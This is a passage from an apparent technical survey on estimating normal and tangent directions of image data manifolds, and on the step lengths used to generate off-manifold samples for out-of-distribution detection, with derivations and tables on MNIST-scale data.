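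Lee and Luo (2026), in *Wasserstein Bounds for Ambient and Latent Smoothing on Data Manifolds*, bound the error from adding noise to the codes of real data and decoding the result. The bound has separate terms for poor reconstruction, for distortion of movements along the data manifold, and for the decoder's response to latent directions that correspond to nothing in the data. A decoder can do well on the first and badly on the other two, so reconstruction error alone is a poor test of whether its tangents are accurate.

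### Blurred reconstructions and mismatched shapes

*Geometry and Generalization* (2021) points out that when an autoencoder reconstructs its input only approximately, for example as a blurred image, its Jacobian need not preserve the data's tangent vectors.

A stroke that moves sideways gives an idea of the size of this effect. Only the pixels near its edges change, in narrow bands if the image is sharp and in wider bands if it is blurred. Suppose that the change in brightness across each edge has a Gaussian profile, of width a in the real image and b in the reconstruction. The angle between the true tangent and the decoder's tangent then satisfies

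cos(angle) = √(2ab / (a² + b²))

If the reconstruction is twice as blurred as the original, the angle between the true tangent and the decoder's tangent space is about 27 degrees (its cosine is √0.8). A fifth of the true tangent's squared length then lies in the decoder's normal space, even though the reconstruction may look quite good.

The normal directions can also be wrong because the latent space has the wrong shape. If a camera circles an object, its pictures form a closed ring. A single latent number gives a line, so the ring has to be cut somewhere to fit it. If the cut is at 0 degrees, the pictures at 1 degree and 359 degrees are almost identical, but their codes lie at opposite ends of the line. A continuous encoder cannot jump from one end to the other, so within a narrow range of angles it runs through all the codes in between and returns tangents that belong to other views. Two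 latent numbers can represent the ring without a cut, but the decoder then also produces outputs for codes inside the ring. These outputs fill in a disc, so the direction towards its middle counts as a tangent even though it is normal to the ring.

Digits are rarely rotated through a full circle, but a class can have gaps. For example, some people write a 7 with a crossbar and others without. A continuous decoder fills the space between the two styles with half-formed crossbars, even if it has a separate surface for each digit.

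Some data have no single tangent space at some points. Zhao and Ni (2026), in *Recovering Weighted Tangent Geometry from a Single-Scale Score Field*, give the example of intersecting road segments. At the junction, the right description is a set of weighted directions. An ordinary differentiable decoder still returns one tangent space there, and its output doesn't indicate the error.

### Measurements on trained networks

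Agarwala, Dees and Lowman (2022), in *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture*, measured the Jacobians of MNIST autoencoders with 2 to 19 latent dimensions. Each Jacobian is the 784 by 784 derivative matrix of the full map g(h(x)), which encodes an input and then decodes it. If this map sent each input to the nearest point on a d-dimensional surface, its Jacobian at points on that surface would have d eigenvalues equal to one and the rest equal to zero.

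On MNIST images the networks came fairly close to this. The leading eigenvalues averaged a little below one, and the round trip caused little rotation. Very small eigenvalues became more common as the latent dimension grew, as expected if some latent numbers were superfluous. However, they increased more slowly than a true projection would require, and no clear gap in the eigenvalues showed how many dimensions are needed to represent the digits.

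This measurement can't detect missing dimensions. In the example of the 1s, an encoder that outputs the slant, followed by the one-number decoder, has a single eigenvalue of exactly one, which is a perfect result even though the model leaves out thickness.

Agarwala and colleagues also tried ten kinds of random-pixel image, far from any digit. For the larger latent dimensions, the round trip reversed orientation (turned a small patch into its mirror image) for about half of these inputs, no better than chance. The eigenvalues also varied more between networks, and some reconstructions looked like digits even though their codes were unlike those of real digits. This instability barely affects the method of Vernekar and colleagues, which evaluates J only at the codes of training images. It matters more for detectors such as GPND, which split unfamiliar inputs into tangent and normal parts.

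Visual inspection gives some further support. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review, reports that the leading tangents of autoencoders trained on digits appeared to correspond to small translations and rotations. Digits do vary in these ways, but recognising a few correct tangents does not show that the model has found them all.

Comparisons with known tangent spaces are rarer. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) made one for the internal activations of language models. It multiplied the tangent directions of the input embeddings by the network's Jacobian. This recovered the true tangent space accurately, whereas an estimate from sampled activations was very noisy. The result is encouraging for Jacobians in general, but the network in that study produces the activations itself, while an image decoder only approximates the process that produced the images. Differentiating the decoder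 exactly can therefore still give the wrong tangents. A fair test for decoders would use artificial images whose true tangents can be calculated, like those of Koulakis and Seibold.

### Normals from neighbouring images

Local principal component analysis (local PCA) can also estimate normals, without a generative model, by fitting a flat surface to an image and its nearest neighbours. *A model-free method for discovering symmetry in differential equations* (2025) describes how to do this by collecting a point's neighbours into a matrix and computing its singular value decomposition. If the neighbours lie close to a d-dimensional surface, only d singular values are large. Their singular vectors are the estimated tangents, and the remaining singular vectors are the estimated normals.

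This is impractical for images because it needs too many data points. The error in the estimated tangent space shrinks like N^(−1/d), where N is the number of data points and d is the dimension of the surface. Halving the error takes 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as much data on a 10-dimensional surface, and about 10³⁶ times as much on a 120-dimensional one. MNIST has only about 6,000 training images of each digit.

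Neighbourhood size is also a compromise, since a large neighbourhood includes more of the surface's curvature and a small one lets noise dominate. *Tangent space estimation for smooth embeddings of Riemannian manifolds* (2012) derives how to sample the neighbourhood to keep the angle between the estimated and true tangent spaces below a chosen limit. *Robust Tangent Space Estimation via Laplacian Eigenvector Gradient Orthogonalization* (2025) addresses noise in the normal direction by replacing the local fit with the gradients of functions that vary smoothly over the whole dataset.

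### Normals from a diffusion model

A diffusion model can supply normals without a low-dimensional code. In learning to remove Gaussian noise of strength σ, it also learns the score, which is the gradient of the log density of the noisy data:

s(x, σ) = ∇ log p_σ(x)

The score points in the direction in which the density rises fastest, which is why the model's corrections lead back to the data manifold.

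For example, suppose the data lie along the horizontal axis of a plane, with a standard normal distribution, and we add noise with σ = 0.01. The noisy data have a variance of about 1 along the axis and 0.0001 across it. At the point (1, 0.01), the score is about (−1, −100), which is within 0.6 degrees of the true normal. The horizontal part comes from the higher density of data near zero, and the vertical part comes from the distance to the axis.

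Stanczuk and colleagues prove that, for any point close enough to a curved data surface, the angle between the score and the direction to the nearest surface point tends to zero as the noise level σ does. The tangent part of the score therefore becomes negligible compared with the normal part. The theorem assumes that the data lie exactly on a compact smooth surface, with a smooth density that is never zero there.

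The proof uses a formula that expresses the score at x as a weighted average of the vectors from x to every point y on the surface, divided by σ². The weight of each y is proportional to its density times exp(−‖y − x‖²/2σ²). When σ is small, the exponential is so much larger near the surface point closest to x than elsewhere that only the points around it contribute significantly to the average.

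*Landing with the Score* (2025) proves that as σ tends to zero, x + σ²s(x, σ) approaches the surface point nearest to x, and the Jacobian of this expression approaches the projection onto the tangent space. Subtracting that projection from the identity matrix gives the projection onto the normal space.

The algorithm of Stanczuk and colleagues, which Kiani and colleagues used for their dimension estimates, has four steps:

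1. Make K noisy copies of the image x, with a very small σ. They use K = 4D, which is 3,136 copies for MNIST.
2. Compute the score at each copy and make the scores the columns of a D by K matrix.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of this matrix and put the singular values in descending order.
4. Find the largest drop between consecutive singular values. The singular vectors before the drop span the normal space, and those after it span the tangent space.

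Stanczuk and colleagues used only the position of the drop in the singular values, which gives the dimension of the surface. But the same calculation also produces the singular vectors, and a random combination of those before the drop could replace the normal v in Vernekar and colleagues' method.

The dimension estimates were tested on spheres, a curve and sets of images, all of known dimension. The spheres and the curve lie in a 100-dimensional space. The curve follows (sin t, sin 2t, …, sin 100t), so no low-dimensional flat surface contains it. The image sets consist of 32 by 32 grey-scale pictures of either squares that vary in brightness or soft blobs that vary in width.

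| Data | True dimension | Score method | Local PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Sphere | 50 | 51 | 51 |
| Winding curve | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| Squares | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Squares | 20 | 22 | 20 |
| Squares | 100 | 100 | 78 |
| Blobs | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Blobs | 20 | 21 | 20 |
| Blobs | 100 | 98 | 18 |
| MNIST | unknown | 152 | 38 |

The score method's count was always close to the true one, while local PCA failed on the winding curve and on the blobs with 100 dimensions. These tests count the normal directions but don't check where they point. The count could be correct even if the vectors were tilted, although a sharp drop in the right place would be hard to explain if the scores had large tangent components.

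The method also tolerated random errors added to the scores. On a 25-dimensional sphere, Stanczuk and colleagues found that the drop stayed in the right place as long as the errors were less than half as long as the scores. The method was less accurate when they concentrated the data heavily on one part of a 10-dimensional sphere. Its estimate of the dimension fell to 7, though local PCA's fell to 3.

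On MNIST, they report the highest dimension estimate over 500 images of each digit, which ranges from 66 for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9. Many individual images gave lower estimates. They argue that the method can easily underestimate the dimension at one image but is unlikely to overestimate it by much. At an image with a low estimate, the drop comes too late, and some directions of real variation are counted as normal directions. Using each digit's highest estimate as the cut-off for all its images would avoid most of these errors.

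Curvature can also cause errors. In 784 dimensions, a noisy copy typically lies 28σ from the original image. Stanczuk and colleagues state that over 99% of the copies lie within 3σ, but that is true only of each pixel separately. If a digit has 120 dimensions, the component of the noise along the surface is about 11σ. At their smallest noise level for MNIST, σ = 0.009, this is a shift of about 0.1, so the normals can be treated as constant only if they turn little over that distance.

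A user who needs only one random normal direction could skip the decomposition and run the network once. On a flat surface with little noise, the score at x + σε is approximately the normal part of ε, negated and divided by σ. If ε is Gaussian, scaling this score vector to length one gives a random unit normal. The result includes any tangent error the network makes at that point, which the full decomposition would partly remove.

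### Noise level, training data and other sources of error

The noise level determines what counts as a normal direction. Ventura, Achilli and colleagues (2024), in *Manifolds, Random Matrices and Spectral Gaps*, study the Jacobian of the score, which describes how strongly the score resists a small displacement in each direction. For Gaussian data on a flat surface, the resistance in a direction where the data have variance λ is

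1 / (λ + σ²)

A true normal has λ = 0, so with σ = 0.1 its resistance is 100. A direction in which the data vary with a standard deviation of 1 has a resistance of about 1, so it is easy to tell from a true normal. A direction with a standard deviation of 0.05 has a resistance of 80 and looks almost like a true normal. Reducing σ to 0.01 separates these two clearly, because the true normal's resistance rises to 10,000 and the other direction's rises to only 385.

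Ventura and colleagues describe three phases as the noise falls. At first, all directions look alike. Gaps then open between groups of tangent directions with different variances. Finally, those gaps become relatively small, and one large gap separates tangents from normals. Picking the largest drop before the last phase could therefore separate tangent directions with strong variation from those with weak variation, rather than tangents from normals. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) looks for the largest ratio between consecutive singular values rather than the largest difference, and reports that its diffusion-based estimates are more robust to noise than those from local PCA.

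Very low noise also causes problems. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) notes that at zero noise the learned score is usually poor away from the data manifold, where there are few training examples. *FiGuRO* (2026), which uses a related estimator, found inflated dimension estimates at the lowest noise levels it tested, and warns that networks too small for the data also push estimates upwards. If the estimated dimension is too high, the method discards some true normals, which is the safer error.

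Too little training data causes the more dangerous error, in which directions along the manifold are mistaken for normal ones. In *Losing dimensions*, Achilli, Ventura and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on subsets of five image collections, including MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The estimated dimension was stable with around 10,000 images or more, declined gradually between 10,000 and 1,000, and approached zero below that. The models had begun to memorise, so the score pointed towards individual training images, and every direction away from such an image looked normal. In their theory, the directions in which the data vary most are lost first. They measured around the origin of pixel space rather than at real images, but the result is still relevant to MNIST, where a separate model for each digit would have only about 6,000 examples.

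A model can have a low training error and still have these problems. In controlled experiments on four branching shapes, Zhao and Ni found that training for 50,000 steps lowered the score error on held-out data but made the recovered branch directions less accurate. *GeoEdit* (2026) found that the Jacobian of a small trained denoiser gave a less accurate tangent to a parabola than an estimate from sample points. A parabola has only one dimension, which is the easiest case for estimating from sample points, so this comparison is weak evidence about images.

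### Encoders that separate tangents from normals

A newer approach trains networks to distinguish tangent directions from normal ones. *MaDeL* (Kim, Ye and Kim, 2026) adds random noise δ to each data point x and trains two encoders on the noisy points. One encoder's features must let a decoder recover x, and the other's must let a decoder recover δ.

In a direction where the data have variance λ, the best linear predictor of x keeps a fraction λ/(λ + σ²) of the input, while the best predictor of δ keeps σ²/(λ + σ²). When the number of features is limited, the x encoder keeps the directions with the most variation and the δ encoder keeps those with the least. Kim and colleagues prove that on a flat d-dimensional surface, a δ encoder with D − d features responds only to the normal space. The same is true to first order on a curved surface, and a test on a spiral in the plane was consistent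 with this.

The added noise is essential because an ordinary autoencoder trains only on clean data, so nothing trains its encoder to ignore a displacement off the surface. The approach is attractive for off-manifold sampling, but a δ encoder would need over 600 features to cover all the normals of an MNIST digit manifold with 120 dimensions. With fewer features, it could find only some of the true normals.

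Kim and colleagues built their encoders to improve generative models. The resulting models stayed closer to the valid data on climate records and molecular angles, and produced protein structures with fewer colliding atoms. This is indirect evidence that the encoders learned roughly the right directions, but none of these tests used photographs.

### Colour images

Several of these estimators run on colour images, but nobody can check their directions exactly because the true normals of photographs are unknown. Achilli and colleagues applied a refined version of the score method to CIFAR-10 and to photographs of faces and of churches, and obtained dimension estimates that varied smoothly with the amount of training data. The original score method needs 12,288 scores for a CIFAR-10 image (D = 3,072), which is slow but feasible.

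Larger photographs are much harder. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, give the cost of the decomposition as proportional to D²K. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, K = 4D means about 600,000 runs of the network, and the matrix of scores alone would fill about 360 gigabytes. Their own estimator, FLIPD, avoids the matrix:

dimension ≈ D + σ²(tr ∇s + ‖s‖²)

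Here tr ∇s is the sum of the diagonal entries of the score's Jacobian, which software can estimate from a few random vectors. In the example of data along a line, σ² tr ∇s is about −1 and the other term is negligible close to the centre of the data, so the formula gives 2 − 1 = 1, the correct dimension. Kamkari and colleagues proved the formula for flat surfaces, and Leung and colleagues extended the proof to curved surfaces and separate surfaces of different dimensions. FLIPD works with Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model, but it returns only the dimension. Its estimates for natural images also depend on the type of network.

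Jacobian-vector products are more promising for finding directions at this scale. *Be Tangential to Manifold* uses them with Stable Diffusion 2.1 to find paths between images that stay close to the data manifold. It looks for directions v that make the product of the score's Jacobian with v as short as possible, since a short product indicates a tangent. Maximizing the product's length instead should give normals, also without storing the Jacobian.

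Stable Diffusion adds and removes noise in a compressed code space, and a separate decoder turns the resulting code into an image. A normal direction found in this space leads off the surface of typical codes. The decoded image still lies on the decoder's learned manifold, however, so it cannot contain pixel-level defects that the decoder cannot produce. Producing such defects requires a diffusion model that works directly on pixels, such as the ones Stanczuk and colleagues trained.

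## How far to move along a normal direction

The fourth premise is that the step, of length β, is long enough to leave the data but short enough to stay near them. The upper limit depends on the reach of the surface. If β is less than the reach, the new point is exactly β from the surface. A longer step may bring the point back towards the surface, or onto the surface of another class. Nobody knows the reach for images of digits or clothes, and Vernekar and colleagues chose β by trial and error.

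### Reach and the tube around a surface

Most points near a smooth surface have a single nearest point on it. Those with two or more nearest points make up the medial axis. The medial axis of a circle is its centre, and that of two parallel lines is the line halfway between them. *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* (Aamari, Kim and colleagues, 2017) defines the reach, τ, as the smallest distance between a surface and its medial axis. A flat plane has no medial axis, so its reach is infinite.

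The points less than r from a surface form a tube of radius r around it. Platt and Sánchez Galán (2025) prove in *Lower bounds for the reach and applications* that if r is no larger than the reach, each point in the tube can be written in exactly one way as a surface point plus a normal vector shorter than r.

A short calculation shows why the reach matters. Let x be a point on the surface, v a unit normal there, and y any other surface point. Then

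‖x + βv − y‖² = β² + ‖y − x‖² − 2β v·(y − x)

Only the last term can bring the new point closer to y than to x, and it is large when the surface bends sharply towards v. A formula published by Herbert Federer in 1959, on which Aamari and colleagues base their estimator, limits this bending: v·(y − x) is at most ‖y − x‖²/2τ. Therefore

‖x + βv − y‖² ≥ β² + (1 − β/τ)‖y − x‖²

If β is less than τ, the right-hand side is greater than β² for every y other than x, so the nearest surface point is still x, at a distance of β.

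### Overshooting

The bowl with points (a, b, a² + b²) shows what can happen beyond the reach. At (1, 0, 1), the unit normal pointing into the bowl is (−2, 0, 1)/√5, so a step of length β leads to (1 − 2β/√5, 0, 1 + β/√5).

| β | New point | Distance from the bowl | Nearest point on the bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.553, 0, 1.224) | 0.5 | (1, 0, 1) |
| √5/2 ≈ 1.118 | (0, 0, 1.5) | 1.118 | every point of a circle |
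| 2 | (−0.789, 0, 1.894) | 0.551 | (−1.303, 0, 1.697) |
| 5√5/4 ≈ 2.795 | (−1.5, 0, 2.25) | 0 | the new point itself |

At β = √5/2, the point is on the bowl's central axis, equally distant from every point on the circle of radius 1 at height 1. As β increases further, the point approaches the opposite side of the bowl and lands on it at β = 5√5/4. If the bowl were a class of images, this sample would be a valid member of the class, but it would be labeled as one the classifier should reject.

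Moving a point outward from the bowl along a normal never overshoots, however far it goes, because the region inside the bowl is convex and so every point outside it has a single nearest point on the surface.

The safe length of an inward step also depends on the starting point. At a distance s from the central axis, it is √(1 + 4s²)/2, which is 0.5 at the bottom of the bowl, 1.118 at (1, 0, 1) and 2.06 where s = 2. The reach of the whole bowl is the smallest of these values, 0.5.

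Aamari and colleagues prove that the reach of a smooth, closed surface is always determined by either high curvature or a bottleneck. The bottom of the bowl is an example of high curvature, with a radius of curvature of 0.5. A bottleneck is a place where two parts of the surface face each other across a gap, and when it determines the reach, the reach is half the gap's width. *Manifolds of positive reach, differentiability, tangent variation, and attaining the reach* (2024) extends the result to more general closed sets, which can consist of several separate surfaces, one for each class.

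For example, suppose one class lies on a circle of radius 0.9 and another on a circle of radius 1.1 with the same centre. Separately, the circles have reaches of 0.9 and 1.1. Together, their reach is only 0.1, because every point on the circle of radius 1.0 is equally near to both classes. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) calls the set of such points the decision axis. An outward step of 0.15 from the inner circle ends 0.05 from the outer one, and a step of 0.2 ends on the outer circle. If β is drawn uniformly between 0.1 and 1.0, 22% of the steps from one circle towards the other end within 0.1 of the other class. As noted earlier, a conditional decoder's Jacobian does not show when a step ends near another class.

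### Adding normal noise and projecting back

Keegan and Ruthotto add noise along the normal directions to help generative models learn data that obey an exact constraint, rather than to create test inputs. Such data lie on a surface with no thickness, and a diffusion model's score grows without limit near it, which makes sampling unstable. The noise gives the surface some thickness, and projecting the generated points back onto the surface removes that thickness.

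They therefore need each noisy point to lead back to its starting point, while Vernekar and colleagues need each new point to actually lie away from the data. The theory applies to both because both need the starting point to remain the point on the surface nearest to the moved point.

On a flat surface, as mentioned earlier, projection recovers the original distribution exactly. Noise with no preferred direction lacks this property even there, because its tangent part shifts points along the surface. For curved surfaces, Keegan and Ruthotto prove a bound on the error:

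TV ≤ 2^(k/2) · exp(−r²/4σ²)

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the original and recovered distributions give to the same event. The noise has standard deviation σ in each normal direction, k is the codimension, and r is any radius below the reach. In the proof, a point moved by a noise vector shorter than r always projects back to where it started, so only longer vectors can cause errors. The right-hand side is an upper limit on how often such vectors occur.

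The factor 2^(k/2) makes the bound much weaker when the codimension k is high. A total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when r is greater than σ√(2k ln 2). This threshold is 1.2σ for one normal direction but 33σ for the 776 normal directions of the MNIST decoder. Most of the increase comes from the Gaussian noise itself, which has a typical length of 28σ in 776 directions.

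Keegan and Ruthotto advise starting with σ below the reach. This is reasonable when there are only a few normal directions, but with 776 of them, a σ just below the reach would produce steps almost 28 times as long as the reach. Vernekar and colleagues set the total length of the step, β, so the equivalent rule for them is to keep β below the reach. Their longest step, β = 1, is about as long as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.036.

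Keegan and Ruthotto's clearest test of the role of reach used a sphere of radius 1, whose reach is also 1. Their results got worse as σ approached 1. The decline was smaller on a plane, where overshooting is impossible, and they attribute any decline there to poorly scaled training data. On the sphere, a step overshoots only if it goes inwards past the centre, which happens to about 2% of steps when σ is 0.5 and 16% when σ is 1. The bound is very cautious, since it allows an error of 52% at σ = 0.5.

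The direction of the noise also mattered. The table gives the total variation distance between generated and true distributions on the sphere at σ = 0.05, where overshooting is negligible. All the models projected their outputs onto the sphere. RealNVP is a normalising flow, a generative model built from invertible steps.

| Training data | Diffusion model | RealNVP |
|---|---|---|
| Normal noise | 0.179 | 0.216 |
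| Noise in all directions | 0.264 | 0.590 |
| No added noise | 0.184 | 0.538 |

Their other experiments are less informative about step length. On the surface of a scanned toy rabbit, with σ = 0.0005, normal noise did about as well as projection alone. On short protein fragments with fixed bond lengths and angles, normal noise produced more varied structures than projection alone but covered fewer of the real ones.

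They also used MNIST, but their only constraint was that the pixel values of each image add up to 100. This defines a flat, 783-dimensional surface with infinite reach. Moving along its one normal direction brightens or darkens every pixel equally, by 1/28 for a step of length one. The experiment therefore doesn't indicate the reach of the much lower-dimensional surface on which handwritten digits are thought to lie.

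Two of their suggestions for future work would suit off-manifold sampling. One is to use noise whose length never exceeds the reach. The other is to reduce the noise where the surface curves more, which in Vernekar and colleagues' method would mean a different β for each image.

### Surfaces known only from data

Keegan and Ruthotto assume the equation of the surface is known. They expect their method to still work with an approximate surface if its local shape is accurate. A decoder may not provide such a surface, because its tangents can be wrong even when its reconstructions look good.

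If every point of the data manifold is within ε of the learned manifold, then a point at distance β from the learned manifold is at least β − ε from the data manifold, however inaccurate the normals are. This guarantee is useful only if β is larger than ε.

Measuring the reach of the data manifold is harder still. Aamari and colleagues prove that no method can estimate the reach reliably without a limit on how abruptly the curvature changes, even with more data or the true tangent spaces. Platt and Sánchez Galán give an algorithm that computes a guaranteed lower bound, but it needs the equations of the surface. In its basic form, it also repeatedly splits a box into 2^D smaller ones, so the first split for a 784-pixel image would produce about 10²³⁶ boxes.

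Another approach is to reconstruct the surface from noisy samples. *Curvature-Driven Manifold Fitting Under Unbounded Isotropic Noise* (Li and Yao, 2026) proves that averaging nearby samples reconstructs it accurately when the noise is small compared with the reach. The number of samples this guarantee requires grows like σ^(−3d−5), where σ is the noise level and d is the dimension of the surface. Even for an 8-dimensional surface, halving the noise multiplies the number of samples by 2²⁹, or about 540 million, though it also makes the guaranteed error smaller.

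Real data also have some thickness, which sets a lower limit on β. Berenfeld, Rosa and Rousseau (2022), in *Estimating a density near an unknown manifold*, model noisy data as filling a tube of small radius δ around an unknown surface. In such a tube, a data point may already be as much as δ from the surface, and a normal step could take it back towards the surface and out the other side. To be sure of leaving the tube, the step must be longer than 2δ. To be sure of staying within the reach, it must be shorter than τ − δ. So a step length that is safe for every data point and every normal direction exists only if

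2δ < β < τ − δ

which requires the reach to be more than three times the thickness δ. Random directions are more forgiving, since they rarely cancel an existing displacement.

### The published range of β

Vernekar and colleagues drew β uniformly between 0.1 and 1.0 for both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They tuned β together with the learning rate and the weight of the reject class, based on the classifier's accuracy on familiar images and its AUROC on one set of unfamiliar images for each dataset. This is a practical way to choose a setting, but it doesn't show that the steps are the right length geometrically.

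In an image with 784 pixels, a step of length β changes the pixels by a root-mean-square of β/√784, or β/28. The published range of β therefore corresponds to changes of about 0.004 to 0.036 per pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Ordinary image files store 256 levels of brightness, so the shortest step changes a typical pixel by less than one level and the longest by about nine.

In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) measured distances between images of different classes, which can be compared with the step length. They used 10,000 images from each dataset, after removing duplicates. They also give 0.3 as an example of the step length researchers use to test MNIST classifiers against small, deliberately chosen changes.

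| Quantity | Length | RMS change per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest step | 0.1 | 0.004 |
| Example threshold in robustness tests on MNIST | 0.3 | 0.011 |
| Longest step | 1.0 | 0.036 |
| Smallest distance between classes, Fashion-MNIST | 2.00 | 0.071 |
| Smallest distance between classes, MNIST | 3.03 | 0.108 |

If the images lie exactly on separate class surfaces, the reach can be no more than half the smallest distance between classes. This upper bound is about 1.5 for MNIST and 1.0 for Fashion-MNIST, so the longest published step is at the limit for Fashion-MNIST. A larger sample could contain closer pairs, which would lower both bounds.

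A random step is very unlikely to land near another class, because it would have to point almost straight at an image of that class, and a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the line from the original image to that one. If the nearest image of another class is 2.00 away, a random step of length 1.0 typically increases the distance to about 2.24.

Curvature could make the reach smaller than the distances between classes suggest. Suppose that a stroke moves sideways and that its edges have a Gaussian profile of width a, as in the earlier example of blurred reconstructions. The image then follows a curved path in pixel space, with a radius of curvature of

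√(aL)/π^(1/4) ≈ 0.75√(aL)

where L is the total length of the moving edges. With a equal to one pixel, the radius is about 4.8 for an upright stroke 20 pixels tall (L = 40, counting both sides). If only a four-pixel stretch of one edge moves, the radius is 1.5.

The centre of curvature lies in the direction of a more blurred image, which makes sense because a blurred stroke is about equally near to sharp copies shifted slightly left and slightly right, just as a point on the bowl's axis is equally near to a circle of points on the bowl. Both radii are longer than the published steps, though finer details could curve more tightly. A random normal also has only a small component towards any one centre of curvature, so overshooting is probably rare for β up to 1.0.

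The steps are more likely to be too short, at least compared with the decoder's errors. Even the longest step would exceed the reconstruction error only if the RMS error were below 0.036 per pixel, a mean squared error of about 0.0013. Vernekar and colleagues report no reconstruction error, but it is probably larger than that because their MNIST decoder has so few latent dimensions. With an RMS error of 0.1 per pixel, a real image would be 2.8 from its reconstruction, and an average step of 0.55 would typically increase that distance by only 2%.

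Despite this, the samples can still be useful, because the step starts from the real image and leaves the data manifold if the normals are roughly right. But ε is probably larger than β in this case, so the guarantee based on β − ε does not apply.

About 22% of the published steps are also shorter than 0.3, the robustness threshold below which researchers expect a digit to keep its label. A classifier should arguably ignore changes this small, but whether it should reject the resulting inputs depends on how "out of distribution" is defined.

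### Keeping pixels in the valid range

A normal step can produce pixel values below 0 or above 1, which no real image contains. This happens constantly on MNIST because most pixels are 0, and a random step makes about half of them negative. Vernekar and colleagues' formula, x + βv, does not correct for this. They intend their method to work in unbounded input spaces too, and one of their sets of test inputs contains values outside the valid range.

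The classifier could learn from uncorrected samples to reject any image with negative pixel values. That rule would not help it reject valid images of unfamiliar things. The classifier rejected letters and clothing well, so it must have learned more than this rule, but it may have learned little else from some of the off-manifold samples.

The usual correction is clipping, which replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. This moves an image to the nearest valid one and, because valid images form a convex set, never increases its distance to any valid image. So a clipped sample is at most β from the image it came from. If four-fifths of the pixels are black, clipping removes about 40% of the squared length of a random step, and the published range shrinks to roughly 0.08 to 0.77.

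Clipping also changes the direction of the step, because black pixels can only get brighter. Every sample therefore has a faint grey haze, which the classifier could learn to detect. The haze is still normal to the learned manifold wherever the decoder leaves the background black for every code, but near the strokes the clipped step may have a tangent component. A longer step can make up for the lost distance but does not remove the haze. A fairer comparison would add a similar haze to some of the familiar training images, so that the classifier could not identify the samples to reject by background brightness alone.

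## Which normal direction to choose

At each training image, Vernekar and colleagues pick a random direction from the 776-dimensional normal space of their MNIST decoder. This takes little compute, but a random direction in pixel space is already almost normal, so using the Jacobian to make it normal hardly changes it. A random direction is also very unlikely to be difficult for a detector. Following the detector's gradient finds harder directions, but the result depends much more on the decoder's accuracy.

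### How much of a random direction is tangent

Let u be a unit vector drawn at random from the ambient space, with every direction equally likely. Rotating the axes doesn't change the distribution of u, so one can line up the first d axes with the tangent space. The D squared coordinates of u add up to one and, by symmetry, all have the same average, 1/D. The first d of them make up the squared length of the tangent part, so on average

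‖u_tangent‖² = d/D

For the published MNIST setting, this gives the 1% mentioned earlier, and fewer than one in 200 draws exceed 3%. An isotropic step of length β therefore ends about 0.995β from a flat surface, while a normal step of the same length ends exactly β from it.

The resulting images are also nearly the same. Removing the tangent part of u and rescaling gives a normal vector v. At β = 1, the images x + u and x + v differ by about 0.0036 per pixel, which is less than one brightness level. Even if the whole difference fell on the 150 pixels of a pen stroke, it would be only about two levels per pixel.

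| Setting | D | d | Tangent share of squared length | Distance from a flat surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published MNIST decoder | 784 | 8 | 1.0% | 0.995β |
| MNIST decoder with 128 latent numbers | 784 | 128 | 16% | 0.91β |
| Colour photograph, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 256 | 0.2% | 0.999β |
| Small feature space | 64 | 32 | 50% | 0.71β |

Even with 128 latent numbers, the lost distance is small compared with the tenfold range from which Vernekar and colleagues draw β. The loss reaches 10% when d is about a fifth of D. The ratio is usually well below that in pixel space, but a detector may work on a short list of features computed by a neural network, where d can be half of D or more. Photographs of dense texture may be another exception, given the near-full local dimensions that Guth and colleagues measured. If a 4,096-pixel texture had 3,500 dimensions, an isotropic step would end only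 0.38β from the surface, though a decoder would need thousands of latent numbers to supply the tangents.

The Jacobian can remove only the tangents that the decoder has learned. If a handwritten digit varies in 120 independent ways, removing the decoder's 8 tangents only reduces the share of the step's squared length that lies along the true surface from 15.3% to 14.4%. It makes even less difference for the kind of clothing with the highest dimension estimate.

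Vernekar and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which is to train the same classifier on isotropic noise of the same length. Based on these figures, isotropic noise would probably do about as well as their off-manifold samples, so their detection results are not evidence that the normal directions matter.

### Normal and isotropic noise in density estimation

Density estimation provides a more direct comparison. Horvat and Pfister (2023), in *Density estimation on low-dimensional manifolds*, wanted to fit a normalising flow to data on a surface. A flow of this kind needs data that fill the ambient space, so they thicken the surface with normal Gaussian noise, train the flow on the noisy data, and recover the density on the surface by division:

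p(x) = q(x) / (2πσ²)^(−(D−d)/2)

Here q is the density of the noisy data, and the denominator is the density of the noise at its centre. They prove that this is exact if almost every noisy point could have come from only one point on the surface, which is true when the noise is along the normal directions and shorter than the reach.

As *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) notes, one can find the exact normal space only for a known manifold. Horvat and Pfister therefore use isotropic Gaussian noise as a substitute. The preprint of their paper, Horvat and Pfister (2021), calculates the error. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, its tangent part has an expected squared length of dσ². The expected ratio of this squared length to that of the normal part is

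d / (D − d − 2)

The tangent error that contaminates the normal noise is 1.0% as large as that noise in the published MNIST setting, 20% for a decoder with 128 latent dimensions, and 107% in the small feature space.

Lee and Luo reach a similar conclusion while pursuing the opposite goal. They add noise to fill gaps along the surface, so they count movement off it as an error. The expected squared length of that movement is (D − d)σ², which grows with the ambient dimension D. This growth is useful for generating off-manifold inputs.

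Horvat and Pfister tested isotropic noise and normal noise on a circle of radius 3, with most of the data on one side. In the plane, both worked very well at σ² = 0.01. At σ² = 1, isotropic noise did clearly worse, while normal noise still recovered the density almost perfectly. When they placed the same circle in spaces of up to 20 dimensions, the gap between the best results for each kind of noise shrank. On spheres, a torus and several other surfaces, the best isotropic result was only slightly worse than the best normal one. Normal noise worked over a wider range of σ on every surface except a thin spiral.

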